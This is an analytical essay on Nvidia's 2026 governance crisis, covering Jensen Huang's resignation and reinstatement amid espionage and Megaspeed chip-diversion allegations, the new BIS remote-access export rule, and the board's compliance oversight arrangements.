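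According to Senjo M R (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO amid Chinese spy scandal*, the short seller Culper Research published a 40-page report in May 2026 on Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang. Culper described her as a former television reporter and finance executive, and quoted a Megaspeed employee who called her "actually still our boss". Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so readers had reason to be wary of Culper's conclusions. But Singapore's police had reached a similar view of her role three months earlier, when they found that she had played it down. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025.

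### From the first spying report to the resignation

At the end of October 2026, the Times reported that US intelligence agencies had discovered a close relationship between Huang and a woman they had concluded was passing information to Beijing. *Trump's Billionaire Pal Targeted in Mystery Woman Spy Plot* (Esposito, 2026) described the report on 29 October and said that President Trump had not told Huang what the agencies had found. Newsweek reported that Trump had been briefed roughly a year earlier and had taken no action.

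On Sunday 8 November, Huang told employees in an email, published as Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, that he had been unfaithful to his wife. He did not name Alice Huang. He promised to cooperate with an investigation the board announced the same day, and the company told ABC News that he was committed to staying on (*NVIDIA announces investigation of CEO amid foreign intelligence target allegations*, 2026). Trump announced that the FBI was also investigating.

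Nvidia's shares opened more than 8% lower on Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Fall More Than 8% After Board Opens Probe* (2026). On Tuesday the independent directors hired the former prosecutor Joon Kim and his law firm to investigate. *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that the board was investigating its chief executive with no chair and no compliance chief. The shares closed that day at $168.80, according to IANS's *Outside investigator to probe Jensen Huang's case* (2026).

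On Wednesday the Times reported a second relationship, between Huang and one of the Nvidia executives he supervised. The Associated Press was unable to verify the report for itself. Such a relationship would be a governance problem even if the claims about Chinese intelligence are false, because a chief executive has power over the people who report to him.

Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director on Thursday 12 November, with immediate effect. The board appointed Kress interim chief executive, and she kept her job as finance chief. The board also made Harvey Jones, a former head of the chip design software company Synopsys, its first chair, and began searching inside and outside the company for a permanent successor to Huang.

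Nvidia's shares opened down 12% or 14% that day, depending on the report, but were down only about 4% by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). The company's market value had fallen below $4 trillion at one point. The shares may have recovered quickly because investors thought Nvidia could manage without Huang or because they were relieved to see the board act, but one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which.

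Nvidia gave no reason for the resignation in its announcement, thanked Huang for his "immeasurable contributions" and did not quote him. The board may have been worried about the intelligence reports, the relationship inside the company, the pressure from Washington, or all of these. The directors did not say that day whether they thought Nvidia had a problem with export compliance. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it didn't matter to him whether Alice Huang was a spy, and that he wanted to know whether Nvidia had "a culture of compliance" or had pushed seemingly illicit sales to raise its revenue. He also urged the board to choose an outsider as chief executive.

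### What the investigation committee has to find out

The board created the investigation committee in its statement of 8 November. Nvidia said independent directors, with help from outside lawyers, would oversee an inquiry prompted by reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. The inquiry would examine "all available information".

The board said in the same statement that it had "no reason to believe" anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets, and that it had confidence in Huang. Directors often try to calm investors this way, but here they took a position on the central question before the investigators had started. Hiring Kim two days later made the investigation more credible, since a former acting US attorney has his own reputation to protect.

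The board did not say which directors were on the committee, when it would finish or whether it would publish its findings. Every director except Huang counted as independent, so there were many possible members. The statement announcing Kim's appointment came from all the independent directors and did not show which of them were on the committee.

More importantly, the board did not mention Megaspeed, export controls or chip sales. *Korean American ex-prosecutor to lead Nvidia probe into CEO's spy scandal* (Park, 2026) also described Kim's task as investigating reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted Huang. The phrase "all available information" might be broad enough to include Megaspeed's orders, and Kim could hardly investigate Huang's dealings with Alice Huang without reading about them. But an investigator can fully answer the question about Huang without tracing a server. The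 oversight committee has no announced duty to look into past sales either, so as far as the public record shows, no group of Nvidia directors is responsible for finding out what happened to Megaspeed's chips.

Press coverage often treats the spying and the smuggling as a single scandal. They could have happened separately. A smuggler can send chips to China for profit without any help from an intelligence service, and an intelligence officer can recruit an executive whose company obeys every export rule. The investigations under way are suited to different parts of the case:

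| Investigation | Began or announced | Subject | Could it show where the chips went? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, then Justice Department | 2024 | Possible export violations by Megaspeed | Yes |
| Singapore police and customs | February 2025 | False declarations about servers | Yes, with records from the US and Malaysia |
| FBI | 8 November 2026 | Huang's relationship with an alleged Chinese agent | Only incidentally |
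| Nvidia's investigation committee | 8 November 2026 | Reports that foreign intelligence targeted Huang | Only if Kim reads his task broadly |
| Megaspeed's outside lawyers | 12 and 15 November 2026 | A count of its chips and a review of its conduct | Yes, if Megaspeed publishes the count |

### Did Megaspeed's chips go to China?

The main reason for suspicion is that US officials noticed Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres had room for, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. The surplus could have gone to China, to data centres that Megaspeed had not disclosed, or into storage until new buildings opened. Cloud companies do buy ahead when chips are scarce, but storage becomes a weaker explanation with each month the chips remain unaccounted for, because idle chips earn nothing and soon become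 outdated.

Another clue is a Mandarin slide from a 2024 presentation, in which Megaspeed told investors that the largest computing cluster of any Nvidia cloud partner stood "in a specific area". Investigators later found a Chinese company with the same branding advertising jobs near a site in Shanghai, for work on restricted Nvidia processors, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data stoking China diversion concerns*. These findings are odd enough to investigate, but they do not prove that the processors are in China, because companies exaggerate to investors and engineers in Shanghai can operate servers in Malaysia over the internet.

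If Megaspeed kept its chips in Johor and rented them to Chinese customers, which may have been lawful at the time, no chips went to China. An inspector could have ruled out smuggling by counting every server and finding none missing, but would still not have known who had been using them.

Restricted chips are smuggled to China through the region. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors, worth about $13.4 million in total, that had gone through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Diverting even a tenth of Megaspeed's purchases would have meant smuggling more than thirty times that amount. But C4ADS had only six months of government records and thinks its figure is almost certainly too low. The Justice and Commerce departments, which have better access, said that prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six investigations over alleged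 chip smuggling worth billions of dollars. Smuggling on the scale of Megaspeed's purchases is therefore plausible, though none of this shows that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

Megaspeed denies the allegations, and said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers. In a statement signed by Tan, its chairman and chief executive, on 12 November 2026, the company said it took its duties under US export law "extremely seriously" and had cooperated with BIS. It had also hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Huang resigns amid spy affair row* (2026). On 15 November it announced a wider internal investigation by outside lawyers and described its business as "legitimate and lawful". Malaysia's trade ministry had earlier seen no clear evidence of violations.

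A census is the right thing to offer. It would be persuasive if the lawyers listed serial numbers and let BIS compare them with Nvidia's and the server makers' records. A total alone would prove little, because Megaspeed is paying for the count and has had since June 2025 to prepare for it.

Neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia had been charged by 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). On 16 November, nearly two years or more into the case, the US departments were still promising to act on criminal conduct that "may have occurred". A week later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, according to Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). A listing does not require proof of a crime. The public evidence supports a strong suspicion that some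 of the chips, or their computing power, reached Chinese users, but it does not establish how many, by what route, or who at Nvidia, if anyone, knew.

### Did Chinese intelligence gain anything through Huang?

US officials told the Times that the Chinese government had recruited Alice Huang and that she had been sharing information with Beijing, but the evidence is mostly secret. An earlier Times report suggested that officials thought she aimed to influence Nvidia to make its advanced chips more available to China.

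The most specific claim came on 22 November, after the board had set up the oversight committee. American intelligence had tracked Alice Huang's contacts with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, from spring 2025 to autumn 2026, according to the Times article carried by The Straits Times as *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026). Officials also believed that she and a business partner belonged to a wider network connected to Megaspeed and possible chip smuggling, which would mean the suspected spying and smuggling were related after all.

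Eighteen months of contact is hard to explain as chance, but the ministry might contact a businesswoman who buys chips that China badly wants even if she didn't want it to. Outsiders can't judge what the contacts meant without knowing what was said, who started them and whether she received instructions or money.

On the day Jensen Huang resigned, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy, and Trump said he didn't know if anyone had. Blanche's answer does not contradict the officials who spoke to the Times, because intelligence agencies can reach a judgement on evidence that prosecutors could not use in court. Singapore held her passport for eight months of the period in question but did not investigate her for espionage. China called the allegations "baseless vilification and smearing" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Board Opens Independent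 Investigation Into Reports CEO Jensen Huang Was Target*, 2026). The Associated Press and Reuters could not reach her for comment.

Even if she did work for Chinese intelligence, it is not known what she obtained. A chief executive is an unlikely source of detailed chip designs, which engineers keep on internal systems. He would know about coming products, which customers would get scarce chips first, and what he expected the White House to decide about China. Any of that would be useful to the Chinese government, and he could accidentally reveal it in conversation. The board said it had no reason to believe secrets were compromised, but this is weak evidence because a private conversation would not appear in the company's security logs.

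Influence is even harder to demonstrate. Huang lobbied Washington to loosen the limits on sales to China, and in January 2026 he won Trump's approval to sell the H200 there. Chinese intelligence would have wanted this, but Nvidia also stood to earn billions of dollars from it, so Huang would have had good reason to lobby the same way even if he had never met Alice Huang.

Huang's treatment of Megaspeed would be better evidence. Kim could look for messages in which Huang helped the company become a partner, moved it up the queue for chips, or told compliance staff to leave it alone. The dates already limit how much spying can explain. Megaspeed became an Nvidia partner in 2023 and made its $2 billion commitment by mid-2024, before the first reported contacts with the ministry in spring 2025, though there may have been earlier contacts that nobody tracked.

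Huang initially described his dealings with her as normal contact with a business customer, according to The Straits Times. It is unclear whether he told the directors this. If he did, they were relying on his word about a customer that the Commerce Department was investigating and that Nvidia had stopped supplying. Companies commonly require executives to disclose close personal relationships with customers' staff. A disclosure would have allowed the board to remove Huang from any decision about Megaspeed without first finding out whether she was a spy.

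## The licensing rule of 16 November and pressure from Washington

On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a 132-page rule that would have required a licence for most of Megaspeed's known purchases. Nvidia announced the oversight committee the next morning, and the rule took effect on 19 November.

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Agencies often use this procedure in emergencies, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies can send comments until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

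### Five countries, and customers who rent

Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The list includes all three countries where Megaspeed was known to operate. No licence is needed if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its data centre in Johor without a licence. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

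The rule also restricts chips according to who will use them. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. The restriction applies to data centres "wherever located", although Johnson described it as covering those in the embargoed countries themselves. Most of the business it affects is outside China.

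"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 points of total processing performance, the score BIS also uses to classify single chips. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, or fewer of Nvidia's newer chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 760 H200s would need a little over one megawatt, far below BIS's 10-megawatt mark for extra scrutiny. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are networked to share work, as Morrison Foerster explained, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites.

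This is a large change in how BIS treats cloud computing. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traced the old position to a January 2009 opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export rules. BIS reaffirmed it in 2014. On Wiley Rein's reading, a Chinese company could usually rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to import. BIS now controls the delivery of chips to data centres that will rent them out in this way, and later changes in how those data centres use them, but it has not declared that renting out a chip is an export.

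An operator that takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips arrive therefore needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence if they want to keep serving them, or they "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already in transit have a separate 30-day grace period.

BIS left two ways for Chinese companies to keep using the chips. It will review applications under the worldwide restriction case by case, which is less strict than the presumption of denial that applies to shipping a powerful chip to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. This exemption could be hard to enforce, since a customer could switch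 the same servers from recommending videos to training a language model.

Another part of the rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. This matters less to Nvidia, an American company, and might even help it by slowing Chinese competitors. BIS also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and restored the older licence requirements for other groups of countries, which should end most of the confusion over what was still in force.

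### The Kallang order, before and after

In the invented example of Kallang Compute's order for Johor, the servers needed about 40 megawatts, which suggests around 26,000 chips. Suppose that a game developer in Shenzhen wants to rent 5,000 of them to train an AI model, well above the threshold. The table shows how the answer changes with the facts of the sale:

| The sale | Before 19 November | Since 19 November |
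|---|---|---|
| To Johor, with no Chinese customers | No application, unless the seller knew of a forbidden use | Licence needed because of the country |
| To Johor, and the Shenzhen developer will rent 5,000 chips | Usually no application | Licence needed because of both the country and the use |
| To Japan instead, with the same Shenzhen developer | Usually no application | Licence needed because of the use |
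| To Johor, but Kallang has an American parent and no Chinese customers | Usually no application | No licence, but the seller has to report the sale |
| To Johor, and the Shenzhen developer arrives a year after delivery | Usually no application | The seller needs a licence to ship, and Kallang needs one to serve the developer |

Before the rule, Nvidia mainly had to find out who owned Kallang and whether the chips would stay in Johor. Now it also has to ask who will rent them, how much computing power each customer will get and who owns those customers. BIS expects "robust due diligence" on all of this. Kallang may order the servers before it has signed its customers, and it has commercial reasons to keep their names from a supplier that also sells to its competitors.

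Nvidia can't rely on a cloud company's promise that it will have no Chinese customers if Nvidia has good reason to doubt it, because the rule uses the same broad idea of "knowledge" as the rest of export law. A cloud company's failure to give that assurance was already a red flag, and now its answer can also determine whether the sale needs a licence.

The country list may be the more useful part for the directors on the oversight committee. Nobody may now ship servers to Johor until BIS approves the sale, so it matters less whether Nvidia's compliance staff can freeze an order. But BIS reads the same papers as Nvidia, and an official in Washington may not learn that the site of Kallang's second hall is an empty field unless someone visits it. If the data centre is in Japan, the seller still has to judge for itself whether it needs to apply for a licence.

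The company that exports the servers normally applies for the licence. For much of Nvidia's business, including most of Megaspeed's purchases, that company is a server maker. Nvidia could therefore follow the new rule in its direct sales and still know little about where most of its chips end up.

### What Congress asked before 17 November

Stanciuc linked the committee to pressure on the board from Washington, but most of the pressure in those weeks was on other people. The clearest example of a letter to the directors is the one Warren sent to the audit committee's chair in June, five months before the board acted.

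On 11 November Warren and another Democratic senator, Chris Coons, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Stephen Miller at the White House (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They asked the three to preserve all records about exports of Nvidia's chips to China and about the suspected intelligence operation against Huang, and to brief members of Congress on the risks. They also asked for written confirmation by 17 November that orders to preserve the records had gone out. Nvidia's board announced its committee that same day by coincidence, as the deadline applied to the government.

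The day after that letter, three Republican House committee chairmen asked Huang, Nvidia's general counsel Tim Teter and Commerce under secretary Jeffrey Kessler to appear before Congress. The chairmen were John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs and Rick Crawford of Intelligence. The title of the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) shows that they had asked before. Huang had resigned by the time they published it that evening.

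Senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees also opened an inquiry that Thursday into the Trump administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Both parties were therefore scrutinizing Nvidia within hours of the resignation, though the Republicans wanted to hear from the company and the Democrats were at least as interested in the administration.

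The requests to Teter and Kessler concern an episode from the previous year. According to unnamed officials quoted by The New York Times, Nvidia's general counsel (Teter's position) contacted the Commerce Department's Megaspeed investigators in August 2025 and cited Kessler's permission. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises that account, including the case's later transfer to the Justice Department at that department's request. Company lawyers routinely talk to investigators, so the contact alone is not evidence of interference. On 19 November House Democrats asked Lutnick about Nvidia's influence over the investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

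If the Times account is right, the committee's three directors have to decide whether Nvidia's general counsel must tell them before contacting officials about an investigation of a customer. The announcement of the committee did not mention the general counsel or include such a requirement.

### Bessent, Lutnick and the missing Entity List entry

While Congress was writing letters, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room over the Commerce Department's failure to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to CBS News and Axios reports relayed by the Milwaukee Sun's *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen's testimony* (2026). CBS News also reported that the department had not added any company to the list since October 2025.

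An Entity List entry for Megaspeed would have applied to every company that handles controlled American products, including server makers, whereas Nvidia's "no sell" decision of June 2025 did not bind other sellers. If Megaspeed kept buying after that, part of the responsibility lies with the department, which could have stopped all of its suppliers at once.

Lutnick's department maintains that it acted "strictly by the book". It had paused its own inquiry when the Justice Department took the lead, and listing a company during a criminal investigation can alert suspects, who could then destroy evidence or leave the country. That argument is weak here, because Megaspeed had known that American officials were interested in it since BIS agents inspected its site in June 2025. The Commerce Department did list Megaspeed about a week after the public argument began, while the criminal investigation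 was still open.

The freeze on new entries also began around the time the United States and China agreed a trade truce in late October 2025. The administration may have stopped listing companies to protect the truce, in which case Megaspeed benefited from a policy towards China and needed no special favour. CBS News reported scrutiny of Lutnick's close relationship with Huang and his connections with Chinese companies. These raise a fair question about his judgement, but they do not show that he protected Megaspeed.

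Critics outside the government focused on enforcement. Chris McGuire, a specialist in China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that "the real scandal here is the lack of enforcement of export controls". In the title of its *TIMELINE*, the advocacy group Public Citizen accused Lutnick's department of mishandling the affair. The Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, asked Lutnick and Huang to testify in December.

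The argument was also reflected in BIS's press release, which described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies normally present their rules as their own work, and Commerce is responsible for export controls. BIS may have meant the phrase as a courtesy to Bessent, or as a way of telling exporters whom to blame. Either way, Nvidia could no longer assume that good relations with Lutnick were enough, since other parts of the administration were now setting policy on its chips.

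### Bills that would go further

BIS can withdraw or weaken its rule without asking Congress, as it did when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. A law would be harder to undo. The AI Overwatch Act, which Mast sponsors, would let Congress review and block licences for sending advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with large arms sales. Mast's committee approved it by a wide margin in January 2026. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines and would push allies to adopt the same controls as the United States, so it would mainly bind toolmakers and affect Nvidia only indirectly. Both were still bills in early December.

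Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, addresses the problem of missing servers more directly. It would require exported AI chips to include a way to check their location, and would require sellers to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere else. With working location checks, officials might have known within days whether Megaspeed's chips were in Johor.

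Supporters of such bills often try to attach them to the defence authorization bill because Congress passes one every year. Inclusion in one chamber's version does not guarantee that a measure will become law. In December 2025, negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the final text after Nvidia had lobbied against it. The act would have given American customers priority for scarce chips, and BIS included a weaker form of this priority in its H200 policy a month later.

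Bills that do not pass by early January 2027 have to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will lead the Senate's Finance and Banking committees. The incoming chairs wrote to Huang on 2 December that his answers would inform their work on export control and tax legislation (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They put Megaspeed's purchases between March 2024 and June 2025 at nearly $12 billion, more than two and a half times the $4.6 billion in Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. The larger figure might include chips that went to other countries or that Megaspeed never received, but if it is correct, the customs records do not account for most of the purchases.

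The senators also asked about a change in Nvidia's accounts. In fiscal 2025 Nvidia reported revenue by billing location. Singapore accounted for more than $23 billion, or 18% of the total, although the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere". During fiscal 2026 Nvidia switched to the location of the customer's headquarters and stopped listing Singapore separately. The senators believe this obscured the sales.

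Nvidia's explanation that headquarters give a better picture of where its revenue comes from is reasonable, and the location of a customer's headquarters also matters under export law. But the change came after investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records, and it removed a number that outsiders had used to spot possible diversion. Nvidia could publish both figures, and the oversight committee could ask it to.

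### Did Washington cause the committee?

The board probably started work on the committee before the rule was announced, though the timing at first suggests a reaction to it. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) relayed news of the rule late on Monday morning in Washington, and Stanciuc was reporting on the new committee about eighteen hours later. In that time, the board would have had to choose three directors, agree on their duties, rearrange two reporting lines and get lawyers to approve a press release.

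By 12 November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the rule was nearly ready and might help the department answer its critics. Nvidia's directors could therefore have prepared the committee with the rule in mind. But the announcement of the committee did not mention remote access, cloud customers or the five countries, which would have been natural subjects for a committee designed around the rule.

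The scandal probably affected the timing of both. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to it, and the Wall Street Journal also saw Huang's troubles influencing the administration. But the scandal more likely sped up a rule that officials already had in draft, because BIS can hardly have written 132 pages of technical rules from scratch in the eighteen days after the first spying report. Moolenaar, who welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), said China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

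Something similar may have happened at Nvidia. Neither the board's self-evaluation nor Warren's June letter had led the directors to announce a new committee. Then, in the five days after Huang resigned, Bessent publicly questioned the company's culture of compliance, the Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement about Megaspeed, and BIS filed its rule. The board's stated wish to engage with government is also consistent with an attempt to reassure Washington.

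The directors had reasons to act even without that pressure. After Huang's resignation, they needed their own source of information about compliance. Under Delaware law, directors are also expected to respond to warnings about a central risk, and shareholders who sue would ask what they had done. Huang's departure may have made it easier to move the compliance teams closer to the board, since he was a founder who had run the company for 33 years and might have objected.

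Government pressure is therefore a good explanation for the announcement's mid-November timing, but a weaker one for why the board wanted a committee. The board's minutes could settle much of this. If the directors discussed a separate committee before the first spying report appeared on 29 October, the scandal only hastened a plan they already had. If the idea first came up after Huang resigned, it would be hard to argue that they would have created the committee without the scandal.

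## Huang's reinstatement and the dispute over the compliance chief

Nvidia's board designed the oversight committee for a company that Jensen Huang no longer ran. Later on 17 November, Harvey Jones opened the quarterly earnings call by telling investors that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also gave a reason for the resignation, which Nvidia had not done five days earlier. *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal* (Kahl, 2026) quotes him as citing "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, standards, and cultural norms".

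Huang was chief executive again within a week. The committee's three directors now had to oversee compliance under a man they had let go and then helped rehire.

### Six days in November

Pressure to bring Huang back began before the call. On 16 November President Trump said he "would certainly not mind" a reinstatement, a day after his Treasury secretary urged the board to choose an outsider. On 17 November Huang wrote on social media that he would be "honoured to answer these calls" if the board thought his return was best. Elon Musk supported him, and current and former employees and investors signed a petition called "Stand with Jensen". Its organisers complained that the board had removed Huang "without meaningful due process" and that nobody had shown them evidence that Alice Huang was a spy.

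They were right that the public had seen very little evidence about her, but Jones had based the resignation on the code of conduct rather than espionage.

Nvidia's shares rose 5.2% in after-hours trading on 17 November, when the company reported about $116 billion in quarterly revenue, but fell sharply that week. In *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting*, Tangermann (2026) wrote that the Nasdaq index had lost all its gains for the year by Friday, and blamed the scandal at Nvidia.

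Trump administration officials spent the weekend planning how to get Huang reinstated and offered Nvidia assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* cites a Semafor report that Trump dialled into a board meeting to argue for the reinstatement.

At 9:54 on Sunday evening, Washington time, Trump (2026) wrote on Truth Social that rehiring Huang would be best for both Nvidia and the country. Tangermann and Kahl date the board's vote to that Sunday, and Nvidia announced it on Monday 23 November. The directors may have voted before Trump posted, so the phone call probably mattered more.

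Trump told CNBC, "I believe my intervention was very important," according to *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* (The Business Times, 2026). *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that when asked whether the fall in Nvidia's shares had influenced him, he replied, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term."

All ten directors voted to reinstate Huang. Nvidia said they had held a series of meetings with him and were satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead". The board had forced him out for not being candid, according to Tian (2026), in *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"*. Nvidia also said that the investigation committee would complete its work and that Huang would cooperate, so the directors vouched for his frankness before their own investigators had finished.

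Some governance experts harshly criticized the board. Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins University called it "crazy" to give in to pressure and bring back someone who had hurt the company's reputation, and said shareholders should demand a new board, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026). Tian wrote that Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale, who has studied boards for five decades, had never seen a weaker board.

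The directors could reply that they work for the shareholders, and the shares rose more than 30% on Monday, adding many hundreds of billions of dollars to the company's value. Kahl saw the rise as evidence of an earlier failure, because the board appeared unable to offer investors a credible alternative to Huang.

Kahl's argument matters for the oversight committee because directors restrain a chief executive partly by being willing to lose him. Before November, nobody knew whether Nvidia's board would let Huang go. Now he knows that it did and that it changed its mind within two weeks, so a director who threatens to dismiss him over a doubtful shipment will be less convincing. Peter Cohan of Babson College told the Associated Press that Huang had learned "he can do anything he wants", which is probably too strong, since Huang also lost his job for eleven days and was brought before Congress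 as a result of the episode.

### The assurance from Washington

Nvidia said the board was confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk because it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government". Mollman pointed out that the company did not name the officials or describe what they had told the directors. Trump said the directors had asked for an assurance about the security threat and his administration had given one, "at least with everything we know". He also said that Huang "did nothing wrong", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia's board before Jensen Huang's return*.

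It made sense to ask the government, because intelligence agencies hold most of the evidence about Alice Huang and Nvidia's directors could hardly assess it on their own. But the public version of the government's answer is fairly thin. On the morning of the announcement, Trump (2026) wrote that the government had "no reason to believe" Huang's return posed a risk, and that the attorney general had confirmed it had no evidence of unlawful conduct by him.

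Finding no evidence of a crime does not show that an executive poses no risk. He may break no law but still talk carelessly to a friend, or a foreign government could blackmail him with something he wants to keep private. Huang's public confession had at least made blackmail over his affairs harder. The FBI's inquiry was also only about two weeks old, and eleven days earlier the attorney general had said that the Justice Department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a spy. Investigators can truthfully report that they have found nothing while they are still looking, and the man who passed on this report had openly campaigned for the result.

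The assurance may also have mattered to the directors because it reduced their legal risk. In *Trump's 'assurance' to Nvidia's board over national security* (Rogelberg, 2026), a corporate governance expert said Huang's return became "inevitable" once it was clear that the board would no longer be "legally vulnerable". A director who asked the government about a security risk and received a reassuring answer is easier to defend than one who never asked.

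But the President cannot protect the directors from state investigators or shareholder lawsuits. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating whether advanced chips or confidential information went to China and whether Nvidia misled investors, and Trump has no authority over him. If shareholders sue, Delaware law protects directors who relied in good faith on outside experts only if the company selected those experts with reasonable care, and Nvidia did not select the President.

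Trump also wrote that Nvidia should continue its "thorough internal investigation" of its compliance with export controls. The board had not announced such an investigation; Joon Kim's inquiry concerned foreign intelligence. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia had "teams of people looking at" Megaspeed (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). If these are Nvidia employees, they ultimately work for the chief executive, who is an important witness in the matter they are investigating. The oversight committee could take charge of that work, but Nvidia has not announced that it will.

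### The committee after Huang's return

Nvidia said in its 23 November release that the oversight committee consisted solely of independent directors and would oversee trade compliance and national security risks. The committee was hiring lawyers with national security experience, who would then hire national security experts as advisers.

The committee remained in place after Huang's return, apparently with the same three members. Unsurprisingly, after six days it had not finished hiring its lawyers, so the directors voted on Huang before the committee had its promised experts.

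Nvidia's description of those experts had also narrowed. On 17 November the company promised expertise in law, national security and trade compliance. Six days later it mentioned only national security experience for both the lawyers and the advisers. This may be loose drafting, since many national security lawyers also handle export cases. If it was deliberate, it would be a loss, because a retired intelligence officer could teach directors how foreign services recruit executives without knowing how to tell whether a Malaysian data centre can run the servers it has ordered.

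Companies often hire advisers through their lawyers to help keep the advisers' findings confidential under legal privilege. An adviser who finds that Nvidia failed to check a customer can then tell the directors bluntly, without writing a document that someone suing the company could easily obtain. But Congress and shareholders may never learn of the finding either.

Nora Johnson, Neal and Dabiri, who all voted to bring Huang back, are not old associates of his on the board. Nada Kakabadse, a governance professor at Henley Business School, told the Associated Press that directors stop being really independent after about eight years. By her measure Jones is no longer independent but these three still are, so long service cannot explain their votes. Huang, the government's assurance or the share price may have persuaded them, and a newer board might well have voted the same way.

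### Two reporting lines for the compliance chief

In the reinstatement release, Nvidia also announced a search for its first Chief Compliance Officer, who would oversee compliance across the company and report to the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee. A week later, on 30 November, Nvidia announced that the compliance chief would report to "the CEO and Board of Directors" and said it was considering external candidates.

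Nvidia had named the board's nominating committee as the one the compliance chief would originally answer to, so any account that initially places the post under the oversight committee is wrong. The summary of Bonifacic (2026), *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*, correctly describes the post as "originally intended to answer to a board committee", but doesn't name the committee. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne also left it unnamed and later mentioned the new committee for national security and export controls, so a reader could easily assume that the two were the same.

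The original plan for the compliance chief to report to the nominating committee made some sense. Company-wide compliance covers bribery, competition law and workplace conduct as well as exports, and that committee already set the procedures for complaints about breaches of the code of conduct. But it would have been odd for the Global Trade Compliance Team to report to one committee and the executive in charge of trade compliance to another. Neal and Dabiri sit on both committees, but the oversight committee's chair, Nora Johnson, was not on the nominating committee when Nvidia last listed its members, and so might have heard from the compliance chief only indirectly.

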